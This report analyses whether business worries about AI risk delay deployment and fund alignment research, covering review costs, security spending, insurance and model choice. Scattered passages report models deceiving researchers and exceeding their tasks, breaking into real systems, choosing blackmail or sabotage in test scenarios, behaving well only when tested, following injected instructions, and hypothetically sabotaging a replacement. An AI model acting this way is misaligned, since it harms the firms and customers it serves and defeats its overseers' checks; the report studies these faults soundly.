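| $5m | 1.66 | 1.84 | 2.02 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| $20m | 0.16 | 1.84 | 1.87 | 1.07 | 0.34 |
| $50m | −2.84 | 1.84 | 1.57 | −0.43 | −2.25 |

*Expected value in millions of dollars.*

Waiting also becomes a better option as the system becomes more likely to be unsound. If an unsound system would cause $5 million of harm and reviewers would prevent 90% of it, waiting is better than review once the chance that the system is unsound passes about one in three.

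These sums include only the harm the firm itself would pay for. If half of the $5 million fell on customers who were never compensated, the firm would value deployment without review at $1.91 million and prefer it to waiting. Deployment with review would still have the highest value, at about $2.05 million.

The last column of the table uses a real measurement from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In that experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's actions. Partway through, one of the permission requests was for a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests.

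In the example, with $5 million of harm, reviewers that poor cost $90,000 and prevent $68,000 of expected harm, so a firm would do better with no review and better still by waiting. At that price, review isn't the best choice at any level of harm unless reviewers prevent at least 28% of it.

Anthropic also tested an automated check, in which a second model examines each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. It stopped 89% of the same commands. Humans caught only six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to just under 90%. In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for individual and small-team customers. Large companies at first had to turn it on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

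Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in showing that it needs less supervision. The testers had no stake in the code, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. A bank employee who approves a few card reissues an hour may well be more careful. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting a task, so people look harder when a request is rare and easy to understand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

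### Starting with low-risk tasks

A firm can also use the system on tasks where mistakes do little harm while it tests the system on the rest. If those tasks bring 60% of the savings and would cause 10% of the harm, the firm can use the system on them during the three-month test, then extend it to everything if the result is good. This is worth $1.95 million, compared with $1.84 million for deploying nothing during the test, and it requires no reviewers.

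Cybersecurity agencies in five countries also recommend narrow use of AI agents. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may carry less risk than automating it.

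In one of its scenarios, an agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. For convenience, the company gives the agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because they attribute every action to a trusted agent.

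The agencies advise firms to limit and supervise agents rather than avoid them. A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encourages organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their cybersecurity, beginning with low-risk uses and adding autonomy and access later. After an incident in August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised having a person review and approve what agents do. A firm that followed this advice could start using agents right away but would be slow to extend them to anything important.

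The guidance is advisory, and common practice in 2025 already went well beyond the non-sensitive tasks it recommends. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. The teams interviewed relied on access limits and supplier contracts, much as Nubank does.

The guidance also warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation. This matters to the case for waiting because the example assumed a test that always gave the right answer. If the test missed more than 36% of unsound systems, waiting for it would be worth less than deploying immediately without review. A careful firm might then choose to start with a small deployment and watch the agent at work.

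### Where approval is compulsory

In some industries, firms can't choose whether to wait. In the United States, a company can't sell software that reads medical scans for signs of disease until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved it. Most such products go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. Riskier new devices usually need clinical data, and collecting it can take far longer than the review.

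These rules slow each product, but they have not kept AI out of hospitals. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, and since late 2024 its guidance has let makers get planned updates authorised in advance. The rules also cover only some uses. Software that drafts a doctor's notes generally needs no clearance, so a hospital can use it while software that reads scans is still under review.

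Aviation has the most demanding standard of evidence. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and testing can't show that. If a system runs for n hours without failing, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate of one in a billion would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop. Makers of ordinary flight software instead trace each piece of code to a written requirement. They can't do that with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers. The European regulator's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves systems that act on their own for later guidance.

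Banks need regulatory approval for only a few uses. In the EU, a bank needs its supervisor's permission before it can use its own credit-risk models to calculate how much capital it must hold, and it must show that it has used broadly similar rating systems for at least three years. American regulators told banks in 2011 to have independent staff validate any important model, whether or not it used AI. An agent that helps customers track a card in the mail needs no such permission. Finance was one of the three most common fields for the agents in *Measuring Agents in Production*.

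Firms in such fields can also be slow to gather evidence when no regulator has asked for it. Two of the teams interviewed for that study spent months collecting and labelling test data because none was public. The team behind the insurance agent learned about the agent's mistakes only when money was lost or a patient's approval came late.

Compulsory approval makes it harder to estimate how much firms' own worries slow deployment. A medical software company that is confident in its product waits as long as a nervous one. The delay comes from the legislature's concern about safety, but surveys would probably record it under regulation. Unregulated uses don't always get careful attention either. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies had built AI into their main business. Thirteen described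 a rush to implement it without properly considering or reducing the risks, and ten said they had to take their suppliers' compliance on faith. The researchers recruited through their own networks and chose only companies that had gone ahead with AI, so a hesitant company had little chance of being included.

### Systems that companies delayed or withdrew

Microsoft's Recall is the clearest case of a long delay. The feature saves images of a user's screen every few seconds so the user can search for things they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on new computers on 18 June. Security researchers then found that other software on the computer could read the stored text fairly easily, and Microsoft postponed the launch five days before it was due. Most customers got Recall only on 25 April 2025, ten months late. By then, Microsoft had encrypted the images,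 required users to confirm their identity before viewing them, and made the feature opt-in. On company-managed computers, an administrator has to enable it first.

Withdrawals can be much faster. In January 2024, a customer of the British arm of the parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat almost immediately, while its human staff kept answering customers. McDonald's took longer to end its test of automated order-taking with IBM, which began in 2021 and involved more than 100 American drive-throughs. In June 2024, it told restaurants to switch the system off by 26 July. Videos of absurd orders had spread widely by then, but McDonald's did not give errors as its reason and said it still expected to use voice ordering in the future.

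OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to a delay over alignment. The model was due in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The reported faults were ones that alignment work is meant to remove. In tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

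But this was a developer's delay, and customers hardly had to wait. They already had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted that month in the newsletter "AI #195". A company that had planned to give GPT-6.1 Astra more independence than its predecessor lost a month or two, regardless of its own opinion of the model's safety.

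Delays inside a customer's own organisation rarely become public, but *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at TV 2, a Nordic broadcaster with about 1,000 employees. One software team had written its own rules for using AI, but its members still disagreed about it. One developer used AI throughout the work and another distrusted it. After a fault in a live system was linked to AI-written code, the sceptic began examining the enthusiast's work more closely, and other developers became reluctant to review code they suspected AI had written. The enthusiast stopped pushing for experiments, and the team carried out none of the several trial projects it had identified as worth doing.

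Human review was part of what failed here, because it depends on colleagues who are willing to do it. The account comes from one interviewee, and Moe and colleagues chose the team because people at TV 2 considered it a particularly informative example of barriers. Even so, other evidence would miss this sort of slowdown. A survey would count TV 2 as an adopter because it uses AI widely, and there was no cancelled project to record because none had started.

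Cases like these can't show how often worry delays deployment. Reporters write about famous companies and funny mistakes, so a chatbot that swears, as DPD's did after years in use, gets more attention than an insurer that quietly drops a claims agent. Firms that deployed with extra checks and had no trouble don't make the news either. Even a complete list of withdrawals wouldn't give a rate without the number of systems in use, which nobody has counted.

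The length of a delay is also hard to measure. Microsoft had announced a release date for Recall, so we can say it was ten months late. Firms that buy AI for their own use seldom publish a date, so their delays are mostly not public, and the best-documented delays are those of companies that sell AI.

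## What worried firms pay for

A firm that deploys AI despite its worries may still spend money to address them. Purchases are better evidence of concern than survey answers because they cost money, but most published spending figures are forecasts or estimates, and very few are recorded sales.

Much of the money probably goes to people. VentureBeat's August 2026 survey asked respondents which reliability investment they expected to grow most over the next year. According to Plumb, 30% chose human review, 26% chose observability tools, which record what a system does while it runs, and 21% chose automated evaluation. Only 11% chose "safety and policy evaluation", which tests whether an agent refuses when it should and follows the company's rules, and another 11% expected no increase at all. Safety evaluation's share was 16% in July, but VentureBeat's samples are small enough that the drop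 could be chance. Because the question was about growth, the answers don't show how much anyone spends.

Nobody seems to have added up the cost of human review, which would appear in company accounts as ordinary wages. If ten million workers each spent an hour a week checking AI output, at $25 an hour, the cost would be $13 billion a year. Over half of American workers already use AI for some task, so the true worldwide figure could be much higher.

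### Security and governance software

Gartner (2026) forecast in August that companies would spend $2.8 billion this year on tools for securing AI, up 83% from 2025, and $4.8 billion in 2027. It divides the 2026 total as follows:

- application security, which protects the AI systems a company builds or runs, $508 million
- usage control, which limits what employees can do with AI tools, $433 million
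- governance platforms, which keep track of a company's AI systems and the rules that apply to them, $275 million
- gateways, which sit between a company's software and the models it calls, $251 million
- everything else, $1,368 million

Almost half of the market is therefore in a category that Gartner doesn't itemise. The four named products mostly control access and keep records, and none changes a model's objectives. That fits Gartner's prediction that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls or prompt injection. Some of the spending isn't for safety, since a gateway that blocks data leaks can also cap the monthly bill.

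Gartner's forecasts for AI governance spending differ. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put spending at $492 million in 2026. The August forecast is 44% lower and doesn't reach $492 million even in 2027. Gartner may have changed its definition or lowered its expectations, and either way readers should treat these numbers as rough. The February forecast also attributed the growth to regulation. A bank that buys a governance platform because a new law requires records is paying to comply, whether or not its managers distrust the model.

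Gartner's May forecast of all AI spending includes $51 billion for "AI cybersecurity", 18 times the forecast for securing AI. The two figures are easy to confuse, but the larger one presumably counts security products that use AI, such as software that spots intruders.

The $2.8 billion for tools that secure AI equals about 4.4% of the $64 billion that Gartner (2026) forecast in July for AI models and the platforms on which companies build with them. Governance platforms come to 0.4%. Security tools make up a much smaller share, about $1.10 in every $1,000, of the $2.6 trillion that Gartner (2026) expects companies and governments to spend on AI this year. That total is a less useful comparison for enterprises because more than half of it is infrastructure such as data centres, and Gartner notes that technology companies have driven most of the spending so far.

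| Item | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| All AI spending, 2026 | $2.6 trillion | Gartner forecast |
| AI models and platforms, 2026 | $64 billion | Gartner forecast |
| Tools for securing AI, 2026 | $2.8 billion | Gartner forecast |
| Governance platforms, 2026 | $275 million (August) or $492 million (February) | Gartner forecasts |
| UK AI assurance, 2024 | £1.01 billion of value added | Estimate for the UK government |
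| CrowdStrike's purchase of Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | $495 million | Price reported in the press |
| Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Applied Compute | $4.5 billion in shares | Announced price |

### The British market for assurance

The UK government has made the most detailed attempt to measure the market for AI testing, auditing and advice. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added. Value added is roughly a firm's revenue minus what it pays other firms for goods and services. The government commissioned the estimate from the consultancy Frontier Economics, whose report is *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*.

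Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the value added. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 firms with other main businesses and 33 companies that use AI themselves. The government's AI sector study from the year before found only 17 specialists. Part of the rise to 84 is probably real, and part may be because the later study focused on assurance firms. The UK government's separate *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* estimated that 66 British companies provide that narrower service.

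Like the failure rates, the £1.01 billion figure has changed in retelling. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, calls it "revenues", but it is value added. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the whole AI sector's 2024 revenue at £23.9 billion and its value added at £11.8 billion. If the ratio is similar for assurance firms, their revenue was around £2 billion.

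Measured by value added, assurance was equal to about 8.6% of the British AI sector. This is much higher than Gartner's 4.4%, but DSIT uses a wider definition that includes consulting, training and some work that developers do on AI. The AI sector figure also leaves out much of what British firms pay to suppliers abroad. By comparison, the country's whole cyber security industry added £9.1 billion, according to the UK government's *Cyber Security Sectoral Analysis Report 2026* (2026).

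The forecast for the AI assurance market has nearly tripled since 2024, although the market has not been measured again. DSIT wrote in 2024 that it could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had for five years. The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 raised the potential to £18.8 billion if barriers fall. Starting from the same £1.01 billion, reaching the first figure would take growth of about 18% a year, and the second about 30%. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), published in June by the technology trade association techUK, still relied on the 2024 estimate. techUK also wrote that customers want assurance but that the profession able to deliver it credibly does not exist yet.

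Customers want assurance mostly to protect their reputation, according to DSIT, and demand is strongest in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where firms already audited themselves before AI. In a DSIT-commissioned survey of 1,347 business leaders, nearly all knew of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 35% had heard of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it misbehaves. Red teaming is the technique on the list closest to alignment work, and few firms are probably buying it, since most leaders haven't heard of it.

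Even buyers with a great deal at stake may not spend much on independent testing. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* summarises a 2026 study of organisations for which an AI error can be catastrophic. These organisations wanted independent testing, partly to check suppliers' claims, but confusion over what was on offer, slow procurement and a lack of money held them back.

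Certification is at an earlier stage. DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK in 2024. UKAS, the body that checks British certifiers, has since been developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company with that certificate has shown an auditor its procedures, but its AI systems could still make mistakes, such as a card-delivery agent giving wrong dates.

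### What the security companies are buying

Large security companies expect demand to grow, judging by what they pay for start-ups. In November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI models, and Dreadnode, which tests AI systems by attacking them, for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). That is more than a sixth of the sales Gartner forecasts for the entire market this year. But a purchase price reflects profits expected over many years, and the two companies' customers have not paid anything close to that sum.

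Two weeks later, Palo Alto Networks announced a much larger deal, to buy Applied Compute for $4.5 billion in its own shares. Its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said the new business "will dwarf" the company's cybersecurity business if it works (Dina, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks buys AI startup Applied Compute for $4.5bn in stock*). Palo Alto Networks bought Applied Compute to train secure open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download, run and modify (Alspach, 2026, *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth*). So the biggest of these deals by a security company is for a start-up that is not really a security business, and it is meant to help sell firms their own models, with security as part of the appeal.

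Alspach also reports one of the few signs of actual sales. Palo Alto Networks said that surging demand for AI security had helped its latest quarterly results beat expectations. But "AI security" can mean at least two things here: protection against a firm's own agents, or against criminals who use AI to attack it. After a year in which AI found software flaws at record speed, I expect worry about such attacks to account for a good part of the surge, and a firm can have that worry without deploying any AI.

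### What insurers will cover

Insurance could put a price on these worries, since insurers have to estimate what a risk will cost before they charge for covering it. But during 2026, many insurers have moved to exclude AI from their policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three such exclusions offered by Verisk's ISO unit, which writes standard wording for American insurers. The broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, from a company's general liability policy if the loss arises out of generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a company's products and finished work.

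Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. Nobody would know how many had adopted them until customers renewed their policies. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a market where most insurers' policies did not mention AI, which leaves insurers and customers to argue over coverage after a loss. In November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability cover, though they could be spreading quickly and still be uncommon.

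AI exclusions may also be hard to apply. Companies now use AI to draft marketing and screen job applicants, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. If a chatbot drafted a leaflet and an employee added a libellous statement, lawyers could argue at length over whether the loss arose out of AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopt broad exclusions, according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh has a stake in the issue because it makes money by finding cover for clients.

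An insurer may exclude AI because many claims could arrive at once, even if it doesn't think AI is dangerous on average. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year. Having each company's staff check more outputs would reduce such a loss, and so would a model without the fault. Preventing such faults is one of the better commercial arguments for alignment work, though it depends on the insurer passing the saving on to customers.

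Some insurers do sell AI cover, but they want the AI tested first. In 2025, the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays out if an AI tool's performance falls far below the level Armilla measured at the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, insures agents that pass an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which covers security, data protection, reliability and harmful outputs. techUK reports that insurers are beginning to consider a firm's assurance practices when deciding on cover. These policies give firms a reason to pay for testing, mostly of accuracy and security.

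"Most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies," Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. She added that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company sells underwriters the evidence to price AI risk, so she benefits if they think they lack it. Hinton and Lucas both report that many of the companies that have lost cover don't know it. If so, the exclusions can't be slowing AI deployment at those companies.

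### Choosing a model

The choice of model is a more direct test, because a firm can pay more for a safer one. The strongest evidence comes from a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026), which their two Republican chairmen published. They concluded that American companies, from start-ups to the Fortune 500, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are inexpensive, customizable and competitive with leading American systems. The committees investigated for seven months and obtained documents and briefings from three companies: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

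Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a small website's summary of the first 20 or so of the report's 50 pages, describes how three companies use Chinese AI models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built its flagship coding model on one from Moonshot AI, which the public learned only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

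Buyers say much the same. The House committees' April letter to Airbnb quotes its chief executive, Brian Chesky, as preferring Qwen to American alternatives because it is "fast and cheap". In their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization as reasons for choosing Chinese models.

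Published tests had already shown a safety gap for at least one Chinese developer. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery said that companies "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

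The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, which cheaply addresses the worry about data because its customers' messages don't go to Alibaba. CNAS's figure is for DeepSeek, and the companies in the House report used many other models. The committees also picked firms that had adopted Chinese models, so their report is good evidence of why those firms chose them but doesn't show how many others considered the same models and refused on security grounds. The chairmen want Congress to support American alternatives, which gives them a reason to stress how attractive the Chinese models are.

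These choices also barely show up in spending data. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing, because the models are free to download and the only cost is computing. A firm that replaces a paid American model with a free one will look as if it has cut back on AI.

### Paying for safety and paying for quality

Surveys that rank buyers' priorities usually put safety below performance. Practitioners ranked them that way in *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study that no vendor of safety products paid for. Gartner, which sells advice to technology buyers and vendors, describes companies as focusing on efficient use, cost control and measurable outcomes. But "performance" in these rankings includes reliability, so a manager who mainly fears wrong answers would also choose performance.

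An example from Airbnb shows how hard it is to separate the two. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Gibson and Elmalaha, describes a model that screens users' content for breaches of the company's pricing policy, thousands of times a minute and in under 200 milliseconds each. On 10,000 test cases, a small open-weight model trained further on Airbnb's own examples matched the quality of much larger commercial models at about 1% of the cost. The engineers say they need accuracy, speed, affordable running costs, and control over the balance between wrongly blocking content and wrongly letting it through.

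The system exists to protect customers, but every item on the list concerns quality or price. The list leaves out resistance to manipulation, which perhaps it doesn't need to include. A model that only returns a score can't send a message or delete a file, so its narrow design removes most of the reason to worry about its intentions. Coding agents can change files, but when Databricks (2026), a data software company, tested several on its own code, its stated aims were still cost and performance.

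A firm that chooses the cheaper model may still value safety. If a commercial model costs $1 million a year and the alternative costs $10,000, switching shows only that the firm valued any extra safety from the commercial model at less than $990,000 a year. With a gap that wide, even a quite worried firm would switch and spend some of the savings on human review.

None of the evidence so far isolates what firms would pay for safety alone. Measuring that would require two models of about equal quality and price that differ on a published safety test. The open-weight market comes close, since several Chinese developers offer similar models free. If firms moved from DeepSeek to Qwen after the same tests showed that DeepSeek's agents were easier to hijack, the shift would show how much firms value safety when they give up almost nothing in quality or price to get it. Hosting companies that run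 these models for customers have the usage records to check. Public download counts would be a poor substitute because they count a hobbyist's download the same as a bank's.

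## Whether that spending reaches alignment research

Most of what worried firms buy doesn't change the model itself. Few banks could retrain the model behind their card agent, but the company that developed it could. Worried firms therefore fund alignment research mainly through what they pay for models, and only if better alignment lets developers charge more or sell more.

### The commercial case

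Customers already pay for models that follow instructions, stay within the task and don't invent facts. The usual example of research that met this demand is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers worked on as a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to score well by that prediction. Developers then adopted RLHF for their products because people found the resulting models far more useful.

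Many alignment researchers had expected aligned systems to take more resources to build or to perform worse. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, defines the tax as what an aligned system requires or loses compared with an unaligned one, including developers' time, computing and performance. RLHF did carry such a tax at first. OpenAI's early models trained this way got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation, but changes to the training recovered most of the loss.

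*The case for a negative alignment tax*, from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argues that the tax can fall below zero, so that the aligned system is also the more capable one. It points out that GPT-4 was both more useful and better aligned than its base model, and that developers adopted RLHF because they had to compete, probably not because they feared catastrophe. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* makes a similar argument. It calls alignment work a tax if a company expects to lose money on it over the next 3 to 12 months, and a windfall if the company expects to make money. Companies choose among the taxes and windfalls they know about, so a researcher who finds a new windfall can change what companies do without making anyone more cautious.

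Commenters on the AE Studio post raised two good objections. The first is that RLHF usually rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who rewarded only helpfulness would probably get a model that customers liked better, since refusals are a common complaint, so training for harmlessness may still make products less appealing. The second distinguishes the average effect of alignment work on a company's products from the extra difficulty of making a very powerful system safe. Alignment work can improve products on average while that difficulty remains large. AE Studio accepted much of this, but replied that developers will build powerful systems anyway, so the techniques most likely to spread are those that are also profitable.

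Developers can also lose money when a model fails its alignment tests. OpenAI's monthly revenue was about $3.3 billion, so if shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost it even 1% of one month's revenue, research that prevented the failure would have been worth $33 million. The real loss could be smaller, because customers could keep using the previous model.

Some investors and developers seem to believe the commercial case. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke several times in the summer of 2026 to Goodfire, a start-up in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. At the time, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, repeats the report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer.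 By contrast, *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, although it found $268 million of venture investment in safety start-ups of all kinds.

The interested buyer in this case was a developer with a security crisis, and its interest isn't the same as demand from ordinary firms. AE Studio does expect ordinary competition to reward alignment, and it would benefit if investors agreed. Its *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares alignment to the design constraints behind the F-16 fighter, which it says became advantages.

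### What one firm would pay

The earlier example of the firm choosing between waiting and human review gives a rough estimate of what a firm would pay for alignment research. The firm's two-year system had a 10% chance of being unsound, in which case it would do $5 million of harm, and the firm's best option was to deploy at once with review, worth $2.02 million. If alignment research cut the chance of an unsound system to 2%, deployment with review would be worth 0.98 × 2.4 − 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.09, or $2.25 million, so the firm would pay at most about $0.23 million for the improvement.

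About $0.19 million of that is extra savings, because the system works more often. Only $0.04 million is avoided harm, because reviewers were already preventing 90% of the harm. The firm would therefore pay nearly five times as much for the gain in reliability as for the reduction in harm.

Larger potential harm changes the price surprisingly little:

| Harm if unsound | Best option at 10% risk | Best option at 2% risk | Most the firm would pay |
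|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 2.05 (review) | 2.31 (no review) | 0.26 |
| $5m | 2.02 (review) | 2.25 (review or none) | 0.23 |
| $20m | 1.87 (review) | 2.22 (review) | 0.35 |
| $50m | 1.84 (wait for test) | 2.16 (review) | 0.32 |

*Values in millions of dollars.*

With these assumptions, the firm would never pay more than about $0.38 million for alignment, however great the harm, because it could wait three months for the $50,000 test. That limit depends on the test being reliable. If the test were worthless, perhaps because the system behaved well whenever it detected a test, the firm facing $50 million of harm would pay up to $0.59 million instead of $0.32 million. Firms would therefore pay the most for alignment when they know that testing fails.

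The firm would also pay more for the sounder system if its reviewers were as careless as the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment. At 10% risk, its best option would then be to start with low-risk tasks, which would be worth $1.95 million, and it would pay up to $0.30 million for the sounder system.

A quarter of a million dollars wouldn't fund much research, but a developer sells the same model to many firms. With 1,000 customers like this one, the improvement would be worth up to $232 million, and the developer would do the research only once. This is probably the best reason to think commerce could fund alignment on a large scale.

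The developer can collect this money only while it stays ahead, though. If competitors copied the method after six months, the developer could charge extra for only a quarter of the two years and would collect about $58 million. Alignment methods also tend to spread quickly, partly because researchers want them to. When Anthropic researchers published their training methods in May 2026, they hoped that other leading developers would apply similar ones. Sharing methods is good for safety, but it makes the research a poor way to win customers.

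### Failures that customers don't see

The price also depends on customers being able to tell a 2% risk from a 10% risk. Suppose half of the models on sale have a 2% risk, half have a 10% risk, and all the developers claim to be careful. Customers who can't tell the models apart would pay about $0.12 million extra for any of them, based on the average risk of 6%. A developer that had spent nothing on alignment would get the same premium as one that had spent a great deal.

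Ordinary use won't reveal the difference if the fault is deception or power-seeking. A bank's card agent that would sabotage its replacement could give correct delivery dates for years, until the bank decided to replace it. One commenter on the AE Studio post argued that RLHF makes alignment worse because it trains models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, which hides the problem. AE Studio replied that without such training, models would tell anyone who asked how to make bombs or anthrax. Customers have reason to pay for fixing visible faults like these, but not the hidden ones the commenter described.

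Hidden problems may be getting harder to detect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that more of a capable model's thinking happens outside its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Customers who read an agent's explanations therefore see less of what led to its actions.

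A firm can also pay for better alignment and still leave the people it was meant to protect worse off. If half of the $5 million fell on customers whom the firm never compensated, the firm would still pay about $0.26 million for the sounder system. But at 2% risk, review would cost $90,000 and save the firm only $45,000, so it would drop the reviewers. Its customers' expected loss would then rise from $25,000 to $50,000.

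The worst potential harms would come from future AI systems rather than those now on sale. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. A firm that buys a model for two years has little reason to pay for research on systems it may never use.

Developers plan further ahead than their customers, but visible failures seem to prompt them to act too. After Anthropic's models broke into real systems, the company announced changes to its practices in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It blamed the break-ins on weak operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents that developers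 publish about a new model, and may have been working on them before the incidents.

### Whether fixes for narrow faults carry over

If customers pay only to fix the faults they can see, their spending reduces hidden faults only if fixing one behaviour improves others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started with fictional scenarios in which a model acts as a company's agent and can gain something by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

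The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the agent behaved well, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the agent reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. But this training didn't reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit.

They then trained the model on examples in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of these examples worked as well on the blackmail scenarios as 85 million had with the earlier method, and the model did better on the audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

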